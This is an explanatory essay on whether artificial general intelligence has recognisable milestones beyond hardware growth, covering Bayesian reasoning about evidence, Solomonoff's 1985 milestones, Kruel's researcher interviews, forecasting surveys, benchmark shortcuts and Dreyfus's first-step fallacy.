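# Are There Recognisable Milestones on the Way to Artificial General Intelligence, Apart from Hardware?

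## What would count as a milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of human cognitive work at about human level or better. Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), traces the term to the physicist Mark Gubrud in 1997. The term caught on in the 2000s as a name for competence across many fields rather than skill at a single game.

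People were forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the term existed. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016, found expert surveys going back to 1973, when almost all the computer scientists who took part thought human-level machines were more than twenty years away. But forecasters have no way to tell how much of the work is done, because there is no agreed design for AGI to measure progress against, as there is for a bridge.

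A milestone is an event or measured level, short of AGI, that people can recognise when it happens and that changes the estimate of how far off AGI is. In the early 2010s, Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers and asked whether any milestone would make them expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) indexes these interviews.

### The terms

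"The full range of cognitive work" is a loose phrase, and companies and researchers define it more precisely in different ways. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Muehlhauser took the term "high-level machine intelligence" from an earlier survey and suggested reading it as a machine that performs at least as well as the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list. The machine is allowed up to six months of training and can cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker. A forecaster has to specify such details before a date means anything, because lowering the threshold to 70%, or requiring the machine to cost no more than a human, would change the date.

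Muehlhauser also expected that by the time a machine matched the median worker in the last occupation, it would be vastly superhuman at many others. Human-level performance at a single job could therefore come long before AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, similarly said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that no single test would persuade him that a machine had reached human level, because it would have to do many different things without gaps in its abilities.

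Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a system (adjust it on data until it performs well) or to run it afterwards. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that may have a fractional part, such as 3.7 × 0.25. A machine with a speed of 10^15 FLOP per second performs a total of about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP of compute in a day.

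An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting a result. Algorithmic progress means finding a better procedure that gets the same result with less compute. For example, a computer looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a million may need a million comparisons if it reads from the top. If it instead checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats, the same computer needs only about 20, or 50,000 times fewer. Muehlhauser points out that good algorithms can make up for weak hardware, and that a large amount of computation can make up for a crude algorithm.

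A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as a school exam. People use benchmarks to compare AI systems with each other or with humans.

### Components, symptoms and causes

People use "milestone" for different kinds of things, which bear on the date of AGI in quite different ways. Building a house offers an example of each kind.

Some milestones are necessary components of AGI. Completing one is real progress, but it is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, just as foundations can sit for years without a house on them. A missing component is a much better guide, because AGI cannot arrive until that component exists. Forecasters use lists of missing components this way. Muehlhauser gives the example of someone who thinks AGI requires hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), long-term memory and a union of logical reasoning with statistical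 learning. Seeing none of these close to a solution, this person concludes that AGI is at least twenty years away. Muehlhauser had not seen anyone base such a lower bound on much more than gut feeling, and he used the same reasoning himself in 2016 when he predicted that AGI would not arrive within ten years.

Other milestones are symptoms, which tend to appear when AGI is close, whether or not they contribute to it. In the same way, a family ordering curtains is a sign that their new house is probably almost ready, although the curtains don't help to build it. If one program began to pass the qualifying examinations of several unrelated professions, some forecasters would take this as a sign that AGI was close, even if they thought examinations had little to do with intelligence.

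Some milestones cause AGI to arrive sooner. Muehlhauser's example is a "tipping point in development incentives". He drew on Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, who had observed that several applications of AI had moved from laboratory research to commercially valuable products. Once that happens, even a small improvement is worth a large sum, so companies invest more, and the investment pays for further improvements. The products need not resemble AGI or form any part of it.

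If a milestone is a symptom of progress rather than a cause, a company can reach it without making the underlying progress, for example by training a system specifically to pass a test. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* warns of such "degenerate solutions", which satisfy the wording of a task but do not carry over to real use. It proposes defining milestones as real-world tasks with economic consequences. Past forecasts give this proposal some support, since predictions about self-driving cars were notoriously too optimistic, while recent predictions about many artificial tasks were too pessimistic. However, self-driving cars are only one real-world case, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

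A single event can be a milestone in three ways at once. For example, a machine that could do AI research unaided would have an ability that AGI by definition includes, would probably appear when the rest of AGI was close, and would speed up the remaining work.

### When an event is informative

An event is informative about the nearness of AGI if it is much likelier when AGI is near than when AGI is far. How impressive it looks does not enter into the calculation. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, gives the size of the change. Let "near" mean that AGI arrives within five years and "far" that it arrives later or never. Write P(event | near) for the probability of the event if AGI is near. Then:

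P(near | event) = P(event | near) × P(near) ÷ [P(event | near) × P(near) + P(event | far) × P(far)]

The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster starts with a 10% chance that AGI is near, so she imagines 1,000 possible worlds, with AGI near in 100 of them and far in 900. Event A happens in 80% of the near worlds and 40% of the far ones, which makes 80 near worlds and 360 far ones. If she sees A, she must be in one of those 440 worlds, so her estimate that AGI is near rises to 80 out of 440, or about 18%. Event B also happens in 80% of the near worlds but in only 5% of the far ones, which makes 80 near worlds and 45 far ones. If she sees B instead, her estimate rises to 80 out of 125, or 64%.

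| Invented figures | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of near worlds with the event | 80% | 80% |
| Share of far worlds with the event | 40% | 5% |
| Ratio of the two shares | 2 | 16 |
| Chance that AGI is near, before | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that AGI is near, if the event happens | 18% | 64% |
| Chance that AGI is near, if it does not happen | 3.6% | 2.3% |

Both events are equally likely in the near worlds, so they differ as evidence only because of how likely each is in the far worlds. People tend to leave out this second figure when they propose a milestone. "We would surely see this before AGI" is a statement about the near worlds only. Electric power is necessary for AGI, but it exists in every near world and every far one, so the ratio is 1 and its presence doesn't change the probability that AGI is near. The absence of a necessary component can change it. If AGI cannot arrive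 within five years unless some component exists today, and that component does not exist, the probability of "near" drops to zero.

Weak evidence can add up. Four events like A, each with a ratio of 2, would together raise the forecaster's probability from 10% to 64%, as much as one event like B. But this holds only if the four are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether AGI was near or far, seeing one would not make the others more likely. Benchmark results often fail that condition because one new training method can raise the scores on many tests in the same month. A forecaster who multiplies all the ratios together then counts the same evidence several times.

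The percentages themselves are harder to obtain. Nobody has observed a sample of worlds in which AGI arrived, so a forecaster has to estimate them, and history gives some reason to distrust such estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. On Yudkowsky's account, "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two, so in the terms of the example, the feeling has a ratio close to 1. He grants that there were signs that flight was coming, which anyone can now identify, but says that newspapers of the time show that people did not know these were signs, or were very unsure.

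So an event with a high ratio can still be useless if nobody at the time knows that the ratio is high. Yudkowsky distinguishes smoke from a fire alarm. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, students completed a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. In later variations, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference, though the smoke was equally good evidence in both cases. Yudkowsky argues that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but it makes leaving socially safe because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He expects no alarm for AGI, only evidence that people can always dispute. A milestone, as the term is used here, has to meet a lower standard than an alarm. A careful forecaster must be able to recognise it and defend its ratio, even if the public does not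 react.

### Two views of what there is to recognise

On the hardware-only view, only the growth of computing hardware meets that standard. Hardware has units, prices and a long record, so anyone can chart its growth and extrapolate. The rest of the problem, this view holds, consists of ideas that nobody has had yet. Measuring progress on that part would require a complete list of the ideas needed, and anyone who had the list would be most of the way to building AGI. Until then, observers can't tell whether a program's feat is a step toward AGI or a clever trick that won't contribute to it.

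On the formula-plus-compute view, intelligence is a definite thing that mathematics can describe, as it describes computation or probability. AGI then requires that description and enough computing power to run or approximate it. Finding the description would be a recognisable event, because mathematicians could check on paper whether a proposed formula does what its inventor claims, years before any computer could run it. The remaining work would be to get enough compute and find good approximations.

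Both camps think hardware progress can be measured, but they disagree about whether the rest of the problem contains a recognisable event. Until somebody finds the formula, those who believe in it can watch for its discovery, a milestone that the hardware-only camp rules out. After that, both camps spend much of their time watching the price of computing.

### What forecasters use without milestones

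If there are no milestones beyond hardware, an estimate of when AGI will arrive has to rely on hardware trends, base rates or opinion.

The usual hardware method estimates how much calculation a human brain does and extends the trend in computing until that amount becomes affordable. Muehlhauser quotes several results that the research group AI Impacts had gathered by 2015. By one method, the hardware was already available for about $3 an hour. Under another set of assumptions, machines would become competitive with a person earning $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055, and a further estimate ran from 2042 to 2087. Estimates of the brain's rate of calculation, on which the method depends, varied between sources by many orders of magnitude, and Muehlhauser put very little weight on the method.

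A base rate is the frequency with which similar things have happened before. The crudest version for AGI treats each year since the field began in 1956 as a failed attempt. If the yearly chance of success is fixed but unknown, and every value was equally plausible at the outset, then seventy failures leave a 5 in 76 chance, or 6.6%, of success in the next five years. After one more failed year, the figure falls to 6.5%, whether or not that year brought a great discovery, because the calculation only counts years without success.

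The remaining evidence is opinion. Muehlhauser thought the survey of the hundred most cited living AI scientists had the best-selected respondents, and their median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2050. He also found that, over decades of published predictions, the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year, as one would expect if forecasters had no marker to measure against. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 paper by Katja Grace and colleagues, who asked some researchers when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every task. The aggregate answers for a 50% chance were 121 years for occupations and 44 years for tasks.

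Expert opinion and hardware trends are not fully separate sources. Muehlhauser suspected that well-known hardware extrapolations had shaped many of the experts' answers, which would make their agreement with the trend lines weaker evidence than it seemed. In 2016, his own 70% interval for the time until AGI ran from roughly 10 to 120 years.

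## Which milestones have researchers named, and what happened when they were reached?

Chess is the best-known milestone that AI researchers named in advance and later reached. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, argued in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual work. A chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, so looking three moves ahead for both sides means considering 30^6 sequences, or about 729 million. People manage by ignoring almost all of them. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought a machine would need rules of thumb to do the same, and such rules might help with other hard problems. Around the same time, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

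It took almost forty years. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Deep Blue used custom chess chips to examine about 200 million positions a second, and it scored them with rules that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand. It could not have played draughts without new rules and probably new chips. The win showed that championship chess does not require general intelligence. It was very weak evidence about when AGI would arrive, because faster chess chips were coming whether AGI was near or far.

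The date of the win, though, was fairly predictable from hardware. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found in the early 1980s that each extra half-move of search made his program about 200 rating points stronger. Each half-move also multiplies the computation needed by a roughly constant factor, so anyone who expected hardware to keep getting faster could estimate when a machine would reach the champion's rating, but they would still have been wrong about what would follow.

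John Tromp, a computer scientist who studied the mathematics of Go, treated those two questions separately. He won a long-standing $1,000 bet by beating a Go program in late 2010, then lost a match to a stronger program in early 2012. At about the same time, he told Alexander Kruel that in his lifetime computers would be proficient only at well-defined, specialised tasks. He had judged the progress of Go programs well, but he did not think it brought machine scientists any closer.

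### Solomonoff's milestones

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of prediction now known as Solomonoff induction, proposed a sequence of milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He lettered them A to G and estimated how long each step would take. Only A had happened when he wrote.

| Milestone | What it consists of | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|---|
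| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting that began modern AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative problem solving | 1986 to 2035, most likely 1987 to 2010 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | A machine with near-human problem-solving ability in the fields it is designed for | A few years after C and D |
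| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

Solomonoff thought the general theory, milestone B, was the most critical bottleneck. It had to explain how a machine learns from data and its own experience, how it devises and tests new concepts, how it stores information usefully, and how to run all this on real computers. He complained that too few people were working on it. The commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply a large store of knowledge about one field, had drawn bright graduate students into industrial work.

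Muehlhauser thought commercial success brings AGI closer because it attracts investment, but Solomonoff thought it was delaying the discovery that everything else depended on. Who is right depends on whether AGI needs a new theory or mainly more engineering, so forecasters have to take a position on that before they can say whether a commercial boom should make their forecast earlier or later.

Solomonoff's schedule requires no further ideas about intelligence after milestone E. Training the first human-level machine is expensive, but its owners can quickly copy its memory into a second one. He thought at most several thousand people were responsible for the advance of computer science, so ten thousand copies would roughly match them. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would halve about every four years. At those prices,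 ten thousand machines would cost $100 billion in 1985 and about $100 million in 2025.

He used two equations for the last step. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, set to 1 at the start, and let R be yearly spending on artificial scientists, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the human community. Then:

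dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the money buys. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733 so that the human community alone doubles x every four years. When the artificial community is as large as the human one, x doubles every two years. As computing gets cheaper, the money buys more artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper still, and c reaches infinity after a finite time.

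With $10 million a year against a starting cost of $100 million, R is 0.1 and the wait is 11.1 years. If R is 1 the wait is 4.6 years, and if R is 0.01 it is 21.5 years. The budget therefore matters surprisingly little, since a hundredfold cut makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations eventually break down. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because people invented new technologies, such as the transistor, and he admitted that his confidence in future ones was faith based on past performance. But he thought that growth of at least a hundredfold, enough for milestone G, was very likely within the eleven years.

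### Did a machine that reads arrive without a general theory?

Large language models are the obvious candidate for milestone D. They learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, across an enormous body of text and adjusting themselves to reduce their errors. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that its model GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the reading and writing part of the SAT, an American college entrance examination. Such models answer questions about almost any English text and use what they have read to write programs or summarise contracts.

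Solomonoff was right about the method for getting machines to master English. He listed three approaches: studying grammar and meaning, programming machines to respond correctly to commands, and having the machine learn the language in stages, as a child does. He expected a combination to work best but thought learning was essential, because the meaning of words depends so much on context that no one could program every nuance by hand.

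Solomonoff seems to have been wrong about the order. The engineers who built these models had a training method and good evidence that larger models made fewer errors. They could not work out from this which abilities a model would have, and they had no agreed account of how it forms new concepts. This is far less than the general theory of problem solving that Solomonoff described. In 1985 he still put that theory in the future, although he had developed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s. So even if next-word prediction is an application of his earlier theory, the models seem to have come before the theory he was waiting for.

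Language models may not meet one part of milestone D. Solomonoff wanted the machine to add what it reads to its store of knowledge "just as a human does". A language model does this during training, but afterwards it can use new text only while that text is in its input, unless engineers give it a separate store or train it again.

Researchers have also begun to reach Milestone C, useful work on self-improvement, without the theory. By 1985 Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat had failed to get his program Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses the company's Gemini language models to rewrite programs and test the results. The company said that one rewritten program had cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The gain is small and people chose the problem,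 but the work meets Solomonoff's criterion.

This is a reason to doubt lower bounds based on missing components. A forecaster in 2020 who accepted Solomonoff's order could have reasoned that a machine that reads was at least five years away because no general theory existed, and she would have been proved wrong within three years. Her mistake would have been to treat the theory as necessary when it was only the route Solomonoff foresaw.

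Solomonoff did allow that Japan's "fifth generation" computer project, which was trying to put a large number of expert systems on one very fast computer, might produce something "superficially like" milestone E without a general theory. He expected serious limitations, because expert systems imitate conscious reasoning and many of the more interesting human activities are probably unconscious. This doubt does not apply to language models, which learn regularities that nobody has put into words. Anyone who still thinks milestone E needs a general theory needs another reason to call what these models do superficial.

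### Kruel's interviews

Kruel asked researchers whether any milestone would lead them to expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Of eleven who answered, five named one, but their answers were tentative. Shane Legg said only that "we'll be getting close", Leo Pape said he would be impressed, and Donald Loveland put three question marks after his answer.

Loveland, who worked on automated theorem proving, named as a milestone a "pure" learning program that could win the quiz show Jeopardy. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions in 2011, but its engineers had assembled it from many hand-designed parts. Michael Dyer, another of Kruel's interviewees, explained how such a program could answer clues without understanding them. If a clue asks for a person and contains "Kitty Hawk", the program can look for names that occur in texts with those words and return the Wright brothers.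 Dyer said it could not read a children's story and explain what the characters wanted.

Language models come much closer to what Loveland had in mind. OpenAI's GPT-3, trained in 2020 only to predict text, correctly answered 71% of the questions in a large trivia collection without looking anything up. Its successors are much better and would probably win at Jeopardy. Loveland's median estimate for full functional replacements for humans was more than a hundred years away, so he is unlikely to have expected a program like this soon.

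Hector Levesque, who works on how machines represent knowledge, named reading comprehension at the level of a ten-year-old. Whether this milestone has failed depends on when machines reached it. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly beat the human score on a Stanford reading test. If that counts as reaching the milestone, the five years ended in January 2023 without AGI. But the test only required systems to mark the words in a passage that answered a question, and a ten-year-old can do much more than that. If GPT-4 was the first system to qualify, the five years end in March 2028, and it is too early to say whether Levesque was right.

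The milestone for Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, was a machine passing a well-constructed, open-ended Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test and reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a character. The judges talked to a person and a machine at once, which is a sound design, but each conversation lasted only five minutes. If five minutes is enough, machines reached this milestone in 2025, but Finin may well have wanted more.

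Legg's milestone was a machine that learns to play a very wide range of games from raw perception, such as the picture on the screen, and transfers its understanding from one game to another. Researchers have reached the first half, learning many games from raw perception. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a collection of Atari games, but it learned each game separately. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used a single network to play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating recorded examples, and there was little evidence that skill at one game helped it with another. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from 2025, can follow instructions in three-dimensional games it has never trained on, though less reliably than in familiar ones.

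At the end of 2011, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all essentially learned, and the ability to solve simple problems, including new ones. He gave AGI itself a 50% chance by 2028, less than a decade after that deadline. By the end of 2019, researchers had built learned versions of each ability, but no one had combined them all in one system. Gato came closest, but it arrived about two and a half years late and lacked hearing.

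Pape, who studied machine learning in Switzerland, wanted robots to win a football match against human professionals. They are still far from doing so. In a three-a-side match between humanoid robots in Beijing in June 2025, the players fell so often that staff carried two off on stretchers. Pape thought human-level intelligence required a body and would take at least several hundred years. How much the progress in language and the failures at football matter depends on how far one thinks intelligence depends on a body.

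### Those who would not name one

The other six named no event after which they would expect AGI within five years. Pat Hayes, a researcher on common-sense reasoning, said there were no milestones in AI, only slow and steady progress. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, thought human intelligence involved so many abilities that there would be many milestones and no single decisive one. David Plaisted said it depended on how many capabilities interacted, and Peter Bentley said too many advances were needed to describe. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist, would be interested to see a robot learn from experience in a complex, unstructured setting, but thought human-level intelligence would perhaps still be twenty years away at that point.

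None of the eleven took the hardware-only view outright. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student, came closest. He declined to name a milestone because predictions about AI had mostly been wrong. Yet he gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2027, and his first reason was that hardware able to simulate a human brain would become widely available in the 2020s. He thought less hardware than that would be enough, but that software might lag the hardware by five to ten years. In practice, he based his forecast on hardware and allowed extra time for ideas, although he also thought research was making good progress.

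Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, came closest to the formula-plus-compute view, although Kruel did not ask him the milestone question. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, which Kruel published in 2011, he claimed that a "blueprint of a Universal AI" already existed. It would solve almost all problems almost as fast as the best possible method, apart from a fixed delay that is negligible for very large problems but not for many real ones. The remaining work was to make the design practical by scaling it down, which he hoped might soon produce general problem solvers that ran on roughly the computing power of a brain. Fifteen years later, the most capable general systems are language models, which are not scaled-down versions of his blueprint.

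Laurent Orseau, who worked on the theory of ideal agents, hoped that by 2025 researchers would know they had built a "core AGI", which would then need five to twenty years of engineering and learning to reach human level in most fields. By the end of 2025, there was no agreement that such a core existed. Some people think language models are one and others think they are a dead end, so even if a core AGI has been built, it was not the recognisable milestone Orseau hoped for.

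A reader who commented on Schmidhuber's interview estimated that AGI needed three to seven more "fundamental innovations", by which he meant advances as important as information theory. He thought one arrived about every 25 years and concluded that AGI would come between 2050 and 2150. But his figures give 75 to 175 years, which from 2011 means 2086 to 2186. Another reader objected that the number of researchers was growing exponentially, so innovations should arrive ever faster unless they also became harder to find. The first reader also pointed out that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published their theory of learning in 1968, but the best-known method based on it appeared only in the 1990s, so the next great innovation might already be in print without anyone recognising its importance.

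The same reader proposed two milestones that machines have since reached. One was a program that beats a chess master without being explicitly designed for chess. On a generous reading, DeepMind's AlphaZero did this in 2017. It used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, although its engineers gave it the rules of each. The other was a program that generates pictures of Manhattan streets realistic enough to fool people. In 2011 this seemed to him "impossibly distant". Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found in 2022 that people could tell computer-generated faces from real ones only about half the time, no better than guessing. Image generators have since become just as convincing with many other subjects, including streets.

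In the last version of his questionnaire, which Gyrodiot reproduces, Kruel dropped the milestone question and instead asked when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Monica Anderson, who founded a company to work on language understanding, gave a 50% chance that a program would understand language like a 14-year-old by 2018, and a 50% chance that AI would reach human level in science and engineering by 2026. If GPT-4 met her first condition in 2023, the same eight-year gap would put the second in 2031. She might well deny that GPT-4 met it, because she insisted on true understanding and offered no test for it.

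### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson objected to a single milestone, but in a 2005 essay he proposed measuring progress with an "employment test", which counts how many paid human jobs a machine could do acceptably. When Kruel asked him about human-level intelligence, he replaced the term with the ability to do around 80% of these jobs at least as well as people. He gave this a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

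The employment test measures gradual progress, so a forecaster can apply it every year without having to guess which ability is decisive. But the result depends on how she counts. Suppose an economy has ten kinds of job and 1,000 workers, and a machine can do eight of the ten kinds, which together employ 100 people. The machine can do 80% of the kinds of job but only 10% of the work.

The list of jobs also changes as machines take them over. Suppose people do 100 kinds of job and a machine learns to do 40 of them. Employers stop hiring people for those 40, and the workers find 40 new kinds of job that the machine cannot do. The share of people's jobs that the machine can do has dropped from 40% to zero, although it is as capable as before. Fixing the list at some date solves this problem, but it means measuring machines against an outdated economy.

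### What surveys found

In a study published in 2011, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, passing the examinations of a third-grade schoolchild (aged about eight), doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize, and exceeding human ability altogether. Most expected human-level AI within decades, which is perhaps unsurprising among people attending a conference on AGI. The respondents disagreed strongly about the dates of the milestones, and also about their order.

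The disagreement about order is the more serious problem. If everyone agrees that school examinations come before the Turing test, and the Turing test before Nobel-quality research, then only one known step remains after a machine passes the Turing test. If the order is uncertain, nobody knows how many steps remain or how long they are. In 2020 AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved much of a fifty-year-old problem, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold could not process written language, but it did the central work for that prize before any machine had convincingly passed a Turing test.

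In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group about much narrower tasks. The 352 researchers who responded had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences, and they estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Five of the tasks are fairly easy to check.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, though not in that tournament |
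| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | No robot could do it by then |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | About 2024 | Language models wrote such code, with errors, in 2021 and reliably soon afterwards |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | About 2026 | Language models could do it by about 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems |

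The researchers predicted poker well, were a few years too pessimistic about essays and code, and were too optimistic about laundry. Their forecast for the Putnam competition was off by about 25 years. Five tasks out of 32 are too few to support a precise conclusion, but the errors went in both directions, so moving every date earlier would not have corrected them all.

Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, when nearly 3,000 researchers took part. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier. When the question was about every occupation instead, the median date moved 48 years earlier. The researchers evidently treated recent progress in language models as a milestone, although hardly any of them would have named a chatbot as one in advance.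 In 2023 the two questions still gave dates almost 70 years apart, so the change of wording shifted the forecast more than the year's events did.

### Degenerate solutions

In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of prose and poems credited to Racter, a computer program written by William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter. Racter filled the gaps in sentence patterns with words from its lists, put the verbs into the right form, and reused some of its choices so that the same names and objects recurred. Critics later concluded that much of the style came from elaborate patterns that people had written for it. If someone in 1980 had named "a computer writes a published book" as a milestone, Racter would have reached it four years later without understanding anything it printed.

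This is a degenerate solution, because the program met the wording of the milestone without the ability behind it. Such a shortcut can turn strong evidence, like event B in the earlier invented example, into weak evidence, like event A. Event B happened in only 5% of the worlds where AGI was far, so seeing it raised the forecaster's estimate from 10% to 64%. If engineers would find a shortcut in another 35% of those worlds, event B would happen in 40% of them, and seeing it would raise her estimate only to 18%. The shortcut weakens the evidence even if no one has thought of it yet, which is why milestones tend to look better before anyone reaches them.

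Careful wording can rule out known shortcuts. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, after playing far more games than any person could. So Grace and colleagues asked when AI would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The median answer was almost 18 years. They also asked when AI would write a story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, a standard that Racter's published book would not have met. The median answer was about 2049.

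The opposite mistake is to dismiss every success as a trick. Peter Gacs, a computer scientist whom Kruel also interviewed, predicted that people would always decide that the tasks machines took over had been unworthy of humans. Forecasters can guard against both mistakes by testing for transfer, which means giving the finished system related tasks that its builders did not prepare it for. Watson did badly on this test. IBM tried to adapt it to recommend cancer treatments, and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on the project before shelving it. Language models do much better, since the same model can answer trivia questions, translate, write programs and explain a joke.

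Levesque tried to design a test that machines could not pass by using shortcuts. His Winograd schema challenge, published with two colleagues in 2012, uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asks the machine what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase, so a program cannot get both right by grammar alone. Levesque hoped that only a machine with common sense could do well. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% of the questions right, and a group of researchers that included both of his co-authors later concluded that the models had defeated the challenge without showing that machines had common sense. These researchers had good reasons to discount the 2019 result, but in hindsight it was a sign of rapid progress, because within four years larger models built on the same principle were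 passing school and professional examinations.

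## Why might hardware be the only progress anyone can measure in advance?

The argument for the hardware-only view has four premises:

1. To say how close a goal is, a forecaster needs a unit of progress, a record of past progress in that unit, and a known target.
2. Computing hardware has all of these. The unit is operations per second for a given price, the record goes back to the first electronic computers, and the human brain offers a possible target.
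3. The missing ideas have none of them. Nobody knows how many there are, how long each will take to find, or how much of the problem each would solve.
4. The abilities of unfinished systems are no substitute. A program may do impressive things by methods that lead nowhere, and general ability may appear only when the last component is in place.

If all four are true, hardware growth is the only progress toward AGI that anyone can identify in advance. Most of the argument is about ideas and unfinished systems, but the claim about hardware has problems of its own.

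### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, objected to counting every working program as a step toward human-level intelligence. He called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon. The monkey does get closer to the Moon, and would get closer still in a taller tree, but it can't reach the Moon by climbing trees.

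Dreyfus had in mind programs such as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which around 1970 could discuss a simulated world of toy blocks in ordinary English and move the blocks on request. Researchers hoped to enlarge such "micro-worlds" until they covered the real world. They failed, and Dreyfus thought they were bound to, because understanding even a simple story takes background knowledge that no micro-world contains.

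The best reply comes from the history of rockets. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres. Many trees are taller than that, so anyone who measured progress towards the Moon by altitude would have ranked the rocket below a monkey climbing a tree. But in 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published an equation that gives a rocket's final speed from the speed of its exhaust and the share of its weight that is fuel. Anyone who knew the equation could work out what a Moon rocket would need and see that Goddard's method might get there, while climbing could not.

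So Dreyfus's objection is strong unless there is a theory of the goal, which makes it much weaker. People who hope to describe intelligence mathematically are looking for something like Tsiolkovsky's equation. The objection also applies to hardware. Dreyfus did not think human intelligence consists of following formal rules, and if he was right, faster computers may not bring us closer to general intelligence.

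### Steady work and insight

*How We're Predicting AI* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) distinguishes steady work, which it calls "grind", from insight. A studio can estimate fairly well when it will finish a video game, because most of the remaining tasks resemble tasks it has done before. Nobody can say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, because the proof needs an idea that nobody has had. Armstrong and Sotala treat Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady curve. If AGI needs new insights, predicting its date is more like predicting the date of the proof.

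But chipmakers also needed new ideas, and no one could have predicted when each would arrive. Their progress was as steady as routine work because it drew on a large number of small ideas. Suppose AGI needs n more insights, each takes t years on average, and the chance of finding the next one does not depend on how long people have been looking. Then the expected wait is n × t years, with a standard deviation of √n × t. If AGI needs four insights that take ten years each, the expected wait is 40 years, with a standard deviation of 20. If it needs a hundred that take 0.4 years each, the expected wait is still 40 years, but the standard deviation is only four.

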